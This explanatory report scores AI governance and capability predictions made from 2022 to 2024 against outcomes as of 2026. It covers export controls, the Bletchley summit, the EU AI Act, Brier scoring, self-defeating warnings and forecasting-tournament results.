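# AI governance predictions of 2022 to 2024, scored against what happened

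## The predictions of 2022 to 2024 and the people who made them

AI governance means using laws, technical standards, company policies, export rules and agreements between states to steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. It was a small field until late 2022, when generative AI, software that produces new text, images, audio or video on request, reached a mass audience within weeks. Over the next two years, governments, academics, company heads, campaigners and forecasters made many predictions about what the technology would soon do and how states would respond.

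Some of those claims were predictions, with a stated or clearly implied outcome and date. Others were warnings that something could happen, with no date or probability, often made by people who hoped to prevent it. As of December 2026, most of the dates have passed, so readers can sort the claims into those that held, those that had the direction right but the date wrong, those that failed, and those that nobody can score. Readers can easily misjudge a claim if they forget when its author was writing and for whom.

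### October 2022 to June 2024

The United States restricted chip exports to China before most people had reason to think about chatbots. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that controls sensitive exports, announced the rules in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). Sellers now needed a licence to ship certain advanced chips to China, or to supply items for supercomputers or advanced chip plants there. If a Chinese firm owned the plant, officials would refuse the licence by default. Americans also needed a licence to help certain Chinese plants make chips. The officials gave weapons, military planning and surveillance as their reasons and did not mention generative AI, though one of them mentioned China's ambition to lead the world in AI by 2030.

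Just under eight weeks later, on 30 November, the San Francisco company OpenAI put ChatGPT online for free. OpenAI (2022) presented it as a research release meant to gather feedback, and warned that it sometimes wrote plausible-sounding but incorrect answers. According to *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (HISTORY.com, 2025), OpenAI counted a million users within five days, and analysts at the bank UBS estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023, a total TikTok had taken nine months to reach.

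OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, in mid-March 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, soon responded with an open letter. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. The letter is dated 22 March, but Mila, the Quebec AI institute founded by Yoshua Bengio, says that he and hundreds of others signed it on 29 March. The signature count on the Future of Life Institute's page later reached 31,810.

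Senator Richard Blumenthal opened a Senate subcommittee hearing on 16 May with a recorded speech, written by ChatGPT and spoken in a clone of his own voice. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified alongside Christina Montgomery of IBM and the psychologist Gary Marcus. Fortune (2023) reported no immediate sign that Congress would write sweeping rules like those European lawmakers were drafting. The German broadcaster DW noted that two committees of the European Parliament had voted for a draft AI law the week before. The subcommittee met again on 25 July to hear Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. Four days earlier, seven AI companies had announced voluntary commitments at the White House, including a promise to red-team their systems, meaning to test them by attacking them.

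The busiest period was the autumn of 2023. On 30 October President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which set out principles for federal agencies and gave an official definition of a potentially dangerous model. On 1 and 2 November the British government hosted about 150 politicians, executives, academics and campaigners at Bletchley Park for the first AI Safety Summit. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed a joint declaration. The *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that a number of countries and companies also agreed that governments should take part in testing the next generation of models before release. It also records that Bengio agreed to lead an international report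 on the state of the science, Britain launched an AI Safety Institute to do its own testing, and South Korea and France agreed to host the next summits.

Negotiators reached political agreement on the European Union's AI Act on 8 December 2023. IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, described the law's requirements as scaled to risk. The law bans a few practices outright, sets strict requirements for high-risk uses, and requires notices and labels for others. It has separate tiers for general-purpose models. IAPP expected the law to come into force in the summer of 2024, and it did on 1 August.

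The second summit took place in between, in Seoul. On 21 May 2024, a group of AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there, which were voluntary promises about how they would assess and manage severe risks. Researchers have since evaluated the policies that companies wrote, as in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

### Who was speaking, and to what end

Almost all of the claims come from documents of six kinds, and their authors wanted different things from them.

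The UK government's assessment for ministers and officials, *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025*, was published in October 2023 and drew on published research, expert opinion and intelligence assessments. It left out military uses and looked no further than 2025, though at one point it refers to "the next 18 months", a slightly different period. It includes a probability yardstick, in which "unlikely" means a 25 to 35% chance and "highly unlikely" means 10 to 20%, and this makes many of its sentences real predictions. Others are only warnings, such as the statement that synthetic media "could" make up a large share of online content by 2026. The government released the paper a week before the Bletchley summit, as part of a discussion pack for the meeting, under the headline *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*. As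 host, it was trying to get other governments to attend a meeting about AI risk and had no reason to play the risk down, though the yardstick did commit the paper to numerical probabilities.

Academic policy papers argue for a course of action. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argued that the most capable models need their own rules because dangerous abilities can appear without warning, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a model once it is in wide use, and models spread quickly. They wanted standards, reporting to regulators and enforcement, possibly including licences. The paper has 24 authors, from think tanks, universities, a law firm, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. According to a note on the front page, being listed does not mean agreeing with every claim, so the paper is not a joint forecast by all 24. Most of its statements about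 the future are conditional, such as that it would be "prudent to assume" the next generation could be dangerous. It influenced later work by providing a list of possible requirements, and *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on how to regulate the same models, refers readers to that list.

Company leaders invited to testify before a legislature use the occasion to describe their firms and ask for policies. Most of Altman's (2023) *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* describes OpenAI's products, customers and safety work. At the end, he asked the government to consider licences or registration for models above a certain level of capability, standards that could change with the technology, and international cooperation. Amodei (2023) made riskier forecasts in his *Written Testimony*. He sorted the dangers into short, medium and long term, and placed the medium-term ones "two to three years"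 away, which from July 2023 means July 2025 to July 2026. He said the gravest of those claims would come true if nobody put suitable safeguards in place, a condition that is reasonable in testimony but makes the forecast harder to check. Both men were also selling the technology they described, so they had something to gain from appearing both powerful and responsible.

The pause letter contains very little that can be scored. Its best-known lines about the future are questions, such as whether we should "automate away all the jobs", and the rest is a list of demands, from new regulators to watermarks on synthetic media. Campaigners write open letters to change what happens next, so if a pause had followed and the feared harms had not, the signatories would have counted that as success.

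Formal forecasting exercises are the only kind of document written mainly to be accurate. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, 169 people gave probabilities on questions with fixed dates, some of them about AI. About half were specialists in the risks concerned, and the others were superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accuracy in earlier tournaments. The tournament closed just before ChatGPT came out, so the forecasters could not take its release into account.

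Most forecasting at the time was much less formal. One forum post, *2023 in AI predictions*, collects remarks from social media and essays and lists them by due date, and its compiler sets an email reminder for each. They range from an 80% forecast for the following six to twelve months to the entrepreneur Siqi Chen's view that within three years "you will either be dead or have a god as a servant". A reader complained that the list leaned towards people who expected powerful AI soon. The compiler acknowledged a selection effect, explaining that long timelines seemed to be the default view, so forecasts of them perhaps did not stand out, while many people in the same circles were making specific, checkable predictions of short timelines. A similar effect probably applies to the claims from these years as a whole, which would make the bold ones look more typical than they were.

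Essayists have the most freedom in making predictions, because they need no committee's approval and follow no scoring rule. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays. He extended existing trends to argue that artificial general intelligence, a system able to do most intellectual work as well as people, was plausible by 2027, and that the US government would be drawn into building it. He had just founded an investment firm based on much the same view. Aschenbrenner wrote the series to persuade, but he was far more specific than a government would dare to be, so it contains many claims that can be checked.

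### Frontier, open-weight, compute

Three technical terms run through nearly all of these documents.

In its plain sense, a frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date, but not everyone writing in this period used the term that way. The British assessment and *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) define frontier models as general-purpose models that match or exceed "today's most advanced models". Read literally, this fixes the threshold at the level of late 2023, which ordinary models will eventually pass. Anderljung and colleagues defined a frontier model as a highly capable foundation model, meaning one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, that could pose severe risks to public safety. They thought the models then in use did not yet appear to have such dangerous abilities, so by their definition the category may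 have been empty in July 2023. They also excluded narrow systems, such as software that designs toxic molecules, whereas the governments at Bletchley included some of them. Biden's order used the term "dual-use foundation model" instead of "frontier model", and defined it as a model with at least tens of billions of parameters that had, or could easily be modified to have, a high level of skill at tasks that threaten security or public health.

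A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. An open-weight model is one whose trained weights anyone can download and run. Once the weights are released, the developer can neither monitor how people use the model nor take it back. Altman told the Senate that OpenAI, by contrast, shared the weights of its strongest systems only with Microsoft and sold access through its own servers, where it could monitor for misuse. Documents from 2023 mostly use "open-source" where a writer today would use "open-weight". Anderljung and colleagues used "open-source" for any model freely available online, even one whose licence forbids certain uses, and acknowledged that many computer scientists would not call such a model open source.

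Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations. Amodei told the senators that the power of an AI system is roughly the product of the number of chips used to make it, the speed of those chips, and the effectiveness of the training algorithms. The number of chips multiplied by their speed and by the length of the training run roughly equals training compute. This measure appeals to regulators because a developer can estimate it before the model exists. Anderljung and colleagues suggested it as a first filter for finding models that might need scrutiny, and added that better data and better algorithms can also produce a leading model.

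### Five questions

The claims fall under five headings, and in each a single word can decide the result.

1. How fast would AI improve, spread and earn money? The word to watch is "deployed". Anderljung and colleagues meant by "broad deployment" that a developer had made a model available, through a chatbot, a free download or an interface that other software can call. An economist would more likely mean that firms had changed how they work, which takes a good deal longer.

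2. How much harm would people do with it? Here "misuse" covers election propaganda, hacking, fraud, sexual abuse images and help with biological weapons. One can count attempts, or damage done, or uplift, which is how much better people do a task with AI than with the other tools they have. The three counts need not agree.

3. Would open-weight models catch up with the best closed ones, and what would follow if they did? Much depends on whether "catch up" means equal scores on a test, equal usefulness in practice, or a gap of only a few months.

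4. Would governments be able to carry out what they decided? This is state capacity. Passing a law, staffing an agency and fining a company are separate events, sometimes years apart, and people who predicted "regulation" did not always make clear which one they had in mind.

5. Would states coordinate with one another? The British government's press office announced that the countries at Bletchley had reached a "world-first agreement" (2023). The text they agreed is full of verbs like "resolve", "encourage" and "welcome", and contains no duty with a penalty behind it. Someone who had forecast an international agreement on AI by the end of 2023 was right if a joint statement counts, and wrong if it takes a treaty. The chip controls belong under this heading too, since they worked only as far as other countries that make chips and chip-making machines went along with them.

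## How a policy prediction can be scored

Before looking at any outcome, a scorer has to decide whether each claim from 2022 to 2024 was a prediction, because many were not.

### Predictions, warnings, conditions and advice

The UK government's October 2023 assessment contains three kinds of claim. The statement that generative AI is "unlikely to fully automate computer hacking by 2025" is a prediction because it names an event and a date, and "unlikely" has a numerical meaning. The statement about what synthetic media "could" become by 2026 is only a warning, because no share of online content would contradict it. The statement that AI built into physical systems without adequate controls "may introduce new risks of failure" is a conditional claim.

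Recommendations are easier to spot. The Munich Security Conference (2024), a yearly forum on defence and foreign policy, wrote in an analysis of that year's elections that governments and technology companies "must continue developing policy and technological solutions" to AI disinformation. This advice may be good or bad, but no later event could make it false.

A conditional prediction can be scored only if its condition is met. Suppose a campaigner said that a disaster would happen by 2025 unless governments regulated AI. If governments did regulate, the claim has no result. If they did not, it can be scored by whether the disaster happened. Real cases are harder to score, partly because governments usually regulate a little, which makes it unclear whether the condition was met, and partly because of words like "adequate". A claim that AI without adequate controls will cause harm cannot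 be scored, because if no harm comes, the person who made it can always reply that the controls must have been adequate.

### Four grades

A prediction is worth grading only if it has a named source, because a grader often has to work out what the person meant by a word. Its original wording must be available, since headlines and summaries tend to drop the "could" and the "unless". It also needs a date, or at least a time frame such as Amodei's "two to three years", and an outcome that a stranger could look up.

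Each claim then gets one of four grades:

- Held: the event happened by the stated date, in the sense the words had when the author wrote them.
- Right direction, wrong date: the event came after the deadline, but no later than December 2026.
- Failed: the event had still not happened by then, or the opposite happened.
- Cannot be scored: the wording fits any outcome, the condition never came about, or the public evidence does not settle the matter.

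"By 2025" could mean by the first day of that year or the last, and the fairer reading gives the author until the last. A prediction that something would *not* happen applies only until its deadline, so a 2023 prediction that an event would not happen by the end of 2025 was right even if the event happened in March 2026. Where the author gave a probability, the prediction counts as correct if the outcome they thought more likely happened, though this test is crude and a Brier score is better.

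### From words to numbers

The probability yardstick makes such scoring possible for British government documents. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) explains that analysts use words because a figure like 55% would look more exact than the evidence allows. Fixing a range for each word ensures that readers understand it as the analyst meant it. It also discourages analysts from avoiding a judgement with phrases such as "if X were to occur then Y might happen", which is roughly the form of the 2023 sentence about inadequate controls.

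The table gives the seven ranges, with the Brier score that each phrase earns at the middle of its range.

| Phrase | Range | Midpoint | Score if it happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% | 2.5% | 0.95 | under 0.01 |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | 15% | 0.72 | 0.02 |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% | 45% | 0.30 | 0.20 |
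| Likely or probable | 55–75% | 65% | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | 85% | 0.02 | 0.72 |
| Almost certain | 95–100% | 97.5% | under 0.01 | 0.95 |

The ranges leave gaps, so no phrase covers 22% or 52%. Analysts rate their confidence separately as high, moderate or low, based on the quality of their information, the rigour of the analysis and how fast the situation is changing. A judgement can therefore be "highly likely" with low confidence. The Brier score uses the probability but not the confidence rating.

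The score is (*f* − *o*)², where *f* is the forecast as a probability between 0 and 1, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. If officials called an event "unlikely", meaning a 25 to 35% chance, *f* is about 0.30, the midpoint of that range. The score is then 0.30² = 0.09 if the event does not happen and 0.70² = 0.49 if it does. Using the midpoint is convenient and makes little difference, since forecasts across the whole range would score 0.06 to 0.12 if the event does not happen and 0.42 to 0.56 if it does.

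Squaring the error encourages forecasters to report what they really believe. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds explain in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* that the Brier score is "strictly proper", which means that forecasters get their best expected score by doing so. Lower is better, and for someone who believes that an event has a 30% chance, reporting 30% gives an expected score of 0.21, reporting 50% gives 0.25, and reporting zero gives 0.30. Without the squaring, the same person would expect 0.42 for reporting 30% and 0.30 for reporting zero, and would do better to pretend to be certain.

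One score proves very little, because events with a 30% chance should happen three times in ten. An average over many questions starts to separate good forecasters from bad ones. Even then, predictions that use the phrase "realistic possibility" show little about a forecaster's skill, because they always score either 0.20 or 0.30.

Average scores are also hard to interpret without a baseline. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a standing contest between people and AI models. In early 2026, superforecasters led with an average of 0.086, and the best AI models averaged 0.103, after adjusting for question difficulty. For comparison, someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

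A prediction can be scored against a baseline, and the choice of baseline can reverse the verdict. Weather forecasters call performance relative to a baseline "skill", as the COMET Program's training page *Forecast Skill* (2008) explains. Skill is usually calculated as 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's score to the baseline's score. Perfect forecasts have a skill of 1, forecasts that match the baseline have 0, and worse ones are negative.

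If an official calls ten events "unlikely" and one of them happens, the official's average score is 0.13. The official's skill is 0.48 against a rival who says 50% every time, but −0.30 against a rival who predicts no change and gives every event a probability of zero, because that rival's average is 0.10. If three of the ten events happen, the official's average is 0.21 and the "no change" rival's is 0.30, so the official has positive skill against that rival.

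In policy, a forecast of "no change" is hard to beat because most proposed treaties and laws are not adopted in any one year. For test scores and company revenue, the harder forecast to beat is that the trend will continue, so someone who merely predicted in 2023 that models would keep improving deserves little credit.

### Warnings that stop what they warn of

A prediction of mass computer failure on 1 January 2000 would have been wrong, but it may have been useful if it prompted repairs. Computer memory was expensive in the 1960s, so programmers saved it by writing years with two digits, which made 2000 appear as "00". The computer scientist Robert Bemer urged caution about this in print in 1971, and wrote in 1979 that programs might fail in 2000. In the late 1990s governments and companies rushed to find and repair the systems at risk. Loeb (2026), in *New Initials, Old Issues*, calls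 the episode a challenge successfully met, and complains that people now look back at it and shrug or laugh.

According to *Performative Prediction* (2023), the economist Oskar Morgenstern held that any forecast published with authority and reach would change the economy it described and so invalidate itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a forecaster can allow for the reaction. If the outcome varies smoothly with the forecast, some forecast equals the outcome it causes.

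Suppose a disaster has a 40% chance of happening if nobody expects it, and each percentage point in the published forecast prompts enough precautions to cut the real chance by 0.6 points. A forecast of 40% would lower the real chance to 16%, and a forecast of 5% would lower it to 37%. A forecast of 25% would be exactly right, because 40 − 0.6 × 25 = 25.

In a second example, the only change is that the government does nothing until the forecast reaches 20%, and then passes an emergency law. Any forecast below 20% leaves the chance at 40%, and any forecast of 20% or more cuts it to 5%, so no public forecast can be right. Governments often act in jumps like this, so the second example may be closer to real policy than the first.

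A forecast that may prompt people to act can still be scored if the forecaster publishes two numbers, one for what happens if nobody responds and one for what happens if they do. Unfolding Atlas' *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* recommends this for AI, and suggests that some of the wide disagreement about AI risk comes from people assuming different responses without saying so. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) states the requirement formally. Let *Y* be the outcome, *A* the response and *F* the forecast. The forecast of *Y* given *A* has a single correct value if P(*Y* | *A*, do(*F*)) = P(*Y* | *A*), where do(*F*) means that somebody sets the forecast to a chosen value. In other words, once the response is known, changing the forecast must not change the probability of the outcome. This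 condition fails if the forecast also affects the outcome in another way, for example by giving criminals an idea.

Hardly anyone in 2023 published separate probabilities for a harm with and without a defence against it, so it is sensible to score predictions as written. An unconditional prediction of a disaster that did not happen was wrong, even if the warning did some good. A claim that the warning prevented the disaster needs evidence, starting with proof that a defence existed before the harm was predicted to occur. A comparison showing more harm in places without the defence would be stronger evidence.

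The elections of 2024 are the main AI case. Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, had likened AI disinformation to an "atomic bomb", but the Munich Security Conference judged the effect negligible in an analysis written after most of the year's votes had been cast. The analysis offers four explanations. The first is that new laws and company pledges helped, in which case the warnings would deserve some of the credit. The others are that campaigners feared for their reputations, that voters had already made up their minds, and that misleading edits of real footage still worked well enough. A writer for Lawfare, a website on law and national security, leans towards the first explanation, suggesting that policies and norms may have prevented misuse. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* argues that AI has not fundamentally changed political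 misinformation, in which case there was much less to prevent.

### The State of AI Report's record

The State of AI Report, an annual survey led by the investor Nathan Benaich, is unusual in publicly grading its own predictions. Each edition ends with about ten forecasts for the next twelve months, and the following edition grades them as hits, partials or misses. A partial had the right direction but missed a specific condition, such as the size of a deal. By the 2026 edition, the report had graded 69 forecasts, with 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. It scored 48% if only hits count, and 57% if a partial counts as half. The three editions from 2022 to 2024 made 29 forecasts, with 15 hits, 5 partials and 9 misses, and scored 52% and 60% on the same two measures.

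The authors also broke down the forecasts in the 2018 to 2024 editions by topic. These are the topics with at least four forecasts, with a partial counting as half:

| Topic | Score | Hits | Partials | Misses | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 75% | 7 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Policy | 67% | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Research | 63% | 9 | 2 | 5 | 16 |
| Hardware | 44% | 3 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Geopolitics | 38% | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
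| Investment | 38% | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The authors conclude that they are better at predicting what the technology and its builders will do than what governments and dealmakers will do within a year. That may well be true, but the sample is too small to show it. If one of the two geopolitics misses had been a hit, the score would have been 63%. The result also depends on how forecasts are categorized. The 2018 forecast that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become part of the US-China trade war is counted under hardware, although it is clearly geopolitical.

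That forecast was a miss in 2019, but by October 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. The authors say their most common error is in timing more than direction, and they give this forecast as an example. Another example is the 2023 forecast that some group would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model. The 2024 edition marked it a miss, adding "let's give it another year", and the authors now describe it as "overtaken by events". The 2021 forecast that Anthropic would establish itself as a "third pole" of research got the verdict "Not yet". All three would count in this report as right in direction but wrong in date.

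Not every missed prediction was just early, though. The State of AI Report predicted in 2024 that investment in humanoid robots would trail off, but it roughly doubled, from $1.4 billion to $3 billion. The report's *Why We Were Wrong About Humanoids* explains that the forecast had confused whether the robots would sell with whether investors would keep funding their development. A forecaster can describe any miss as early if the prediction has no final deadline.

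People who urge caution can fairly object to having their warnings scored against a deadline. In Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, a doctor warns a patient not to take 100 mg of an experimental drug. The patient takes it and is fine, and the doctor then warns against a higher dose. Nobody knows which dose is dangerous, so a sensible warning has to come before that dose is reached, and the doctor may give several warnings before one proves right. The doctor never predicted harm at 100 mg, so it would be a mistake to score that warning as a failed prediction.

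A score can also measure how late a prediction is. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) does this for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that the same group published in 2025. It compares how fast each predicted quantity actually moved with its pace in the scenario, so that 1 means on pace and 0.5 means half as fast. The overall pace for 2025 was about 0.65. Averaging the fifteen predictions individually gives a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84, but seven of them concerned computing power, so the group preferred to average by category. The method suits quantities that climb steadily, like revenue or a test score, but is of little use for scoring a prediction about whether a law will pass.

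The State of AI Report's list also has claims too vague to grade. One forecast from 2018 was that deep learning, the technique behind today's AI, would "continue to dominate the discussion" without major alternatives. The report graded it "partial" and added that it was "not entirely clear how to evaluate this". Dan Luu, who reviewed the records of well-known futurists, also found John Naisbitt's predictions too vague to score. A claim cannot be scored if the scorer can't think of an outcome that would have made it wrong.

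A score can also depend on who does the grading. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil once counted 102 of 108 of his own predictions as correct, while *Assessing Kurzweil* reports that outside assessors put the figure below 50%. The State of AI Report also grades its own predictions, and advises readers to treat the partial marks "with appropriate suspicion". In *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions* (2025), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called the report's marks for 2024 "tough but fair" and quoted another reader who thought it could have claimed seven or eight out of ten instead of five.

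The marks for the 2023 forecasts look more lenient. The full scorecard, in the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027*, counts as a hit the forecast that an AI-generated song would enter the Billboard Hot 100's top ten or Spotify's Top Hits of 2024, because one song had "already" done so and another had reached number 27 in Germany. But a song from before the forecast cannot fulfil it, and 27th in Germany is not the top ten. The scorecard also counts as a hit the forecast that a large AI company would buy or build a specialist chip firm, because Sam Altman was reportedly raising money and the big cloud companies were designing chips. According to a note, the 2024 edition had "broadened" the wording. On a strict reading, 2023 had three hits instead of five.

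The authors say they never edit a forecast after publication, which makes that note awkward. A second forecast may also have been edited. The scorecard has a 2025 forecast that President Trump would issue an order banning state AI laws "that is found unconstitutional by SCOTUS", the Supreme Court. Mowshowitz's 2025 list says only that Trump would issue an "unconstitutional" order. Mowshowitz may have shortened the forecast, but the longer version is much harder to fulfil, and the authors scored it as partial because they could find no such ruling.

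Forecasters can also raise their scores by choosing easy questions. Mowshowitz thought two of the 2024 hits were fairly easy calls. One was a "nothing changes" forecast that rivals would not seriously weaken the chipmaker Nvidia's position. *The Year AI Went Industrial* (2025), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, described the next year's ten predictions as mostly "matters of course". Only two of them were hits, with five partials and three misses, so outsiders can misjudge difficulty as well.

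Probabilities written down in advance are a better guide than the hit rate. Mowshowitz had asked two AI models, OpenAI's GPT-5-Pro and Anthropic's Sonnet, for the probability of each of the ten forecasts, and GPT-5-Pro's answers implied that about three would come true. If forecasts that partly came true count as misses, the average Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.16 for GPT-5-Pro and 0.13 for Sonnet, against 0.20 for someone who said that none would happen. Two hits in ten was therefore a slightly poor result for difficult questions, and much less bad than 20% sounds. Forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament can be scored the same way, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of its resolved questions. Very few of the policy claims made in 2023 can be scored like this.

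A forecaster can easily look accurate by choosing which predictions to show. The State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* lists eleven of the report's forecasts, including the 2023 prediction that global AI governance would make limited progress beyond voluntary commitments. Ten of the eleven were hits and one was a partial hit, though the full record appears near the top of the same page.

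## How fast AI improved, spread and earned money

People who wrote in 2023 about the fast "deployment" of AI could have meant that models would be able to do more, that more people and firms would use them, that the companies selling them would earn more, or that the economy would change, with higher output per worker or fewer jobs. Early writing often treated each of these as if it would follow from the one before within a year or so. The four have since moved at very different speeds, so a forecaster could easily be too cautious about one and too bold about another.

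In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public separate questions about what AI would be able to do by 2030 and what would happen to the US economy. The experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they had different views of how highly capable AI would affect it, and less because they disagreed about how soon such AI would arrive. A correct forecast of what models can do is therefore a weak guide to growth or employment.

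### What models can do

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament shows what informed people expected just before ChatGPT. Its 169 participants went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers wanted to reward accurate predictions and written reasons that made other people's predictions more accurate. Of the 172 questions, 38 have known answers.

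Several of those 38 concerned AI. Participants had to forecast scores on MATH, a set of competition problems without multiple-choice answers; on MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exam questions from high school to postgraduate level; and on QuALITY, a reading test with long passages. They also had to say when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute has published the probability that each group gave to what happened:

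| Test | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups thought all four results unlikely, but all four happened. If each result counts as a yes-or-no event, the specialists' average Brier score is 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, and lower scores are better.

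The superforecasters look much worse on these questions than over the whole set. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the difference between the best and worst groups was not statistically significant. The participants were not pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost between $3.50 and $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least thirty times as much as the machines actually did.

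Individual participants also failed to beat either of the simple rules, "no change" and "the trend continues". The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's. It may have beaten the "no change" rule, but the institute found no sign that it beat the trend. The comparison covers all the resolved questions, and many of those were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which simple rules predict very well. The result therefore doesn't show that anyone could have predicted AI progress in 2022 by extending a trend line.

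In mid-2022, Google's Minerva model raised the record on MATH from 7% to 50%, a jump that a linear extrapolation of earlier scores would not have predicted. The news came out around the deadline for the tournament's first stage. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, found that the superforecasters had missed the Minerva result and had given only a 5% chance of a score above 55% in 2024. They raised their forecasts in the later stages, but the record reached 69.6% by June 2023, a year before the date they were forecasting.

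Steinhardt had been paying people to forecast the same tests since 2021. The first group expected a MATH score of 12.7% by the middle of 2022, and the result was 50.3%. Steinhardt then published a personal forecast for June 2023, with full reasoning. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, both fairly close to the median. The public forecasting site Metaculus did slightly better. Traders on another platform, Hypermind, greatly underestimated the MMLU score for the second year in a row.

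Those results suggest that people who follow the field closely learned from the 2022 shock faster than generalists did. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) draws the same lesson from them and recommends frequent tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, with a record of who is accurate. The evidence is thin, though. Steinhardt had only two tests, and pointed out that experts who register a forecast may be better forecasters than experts in general. Experts Steinhardt had spoken to informally a year earlier had also guessed too low.

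By late 2024 the enthusiasts, at least, had caught up. AI Digest, a website about AI progress, ran a survey asking people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. It drew 421 respondents, mostly through social media and a newsletter, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. According to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025), the survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. OpenAI announced a much stronger model, o3, partway through, so later respondents had an easier job. The research group Epoch AI helped to analyse the results, which appear in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*:

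| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning engineering (a human expert scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
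| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans who named technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The median forecasts for the five tests were about right overall, with one too high, two nearly exact and two too low. The largest error was on Cybench, where some respondents had not extended the existing trend and many assumed that companies would be reluctant to publish high hacking scores because doing so would draw scrutiny.

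Forecasters who expected human-level AI soon were no more accurate than those who expected it later. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* also reports that three of the project's staff, who expected very fast progress, finished 10th, 16th and 41st. They fell furthest behind on the two engineering tests, where they had expected even more progress than occurred.

These results don't show that the superforecasters of 2022 had improved, because different people made the forecasts. They also cover only one year, and progress was faster the next. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who finished third in the survey, published forecasts for 2026 on the blog Planned Obsolescence. She predicted a score of 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of tests into a single scale and then stood at 154. In November Epoch AI reported a score of 174. Cotra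 also thought it about 80% likely that by the end of the year no AI would be able to write, from scratch, a paper fit for a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science. In September OpenAI published a solution by its AI agents to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, cite the solution as an example of AI speeding up research.

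### How many people and firms use them

In October 2023 the research firm Gartner predicted that more than 80% of enterprises would have used generative AI models, or software built on them, by 2026, up from under 5% in 2023. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024) reported Census Bureau figures showing that 3.7% of US firms used AI in September 2023 and 5.4% in February 2024. Firms' own plans implied much slower growth than Gartner predicted, to about 6.6% by the autumn of 2024.

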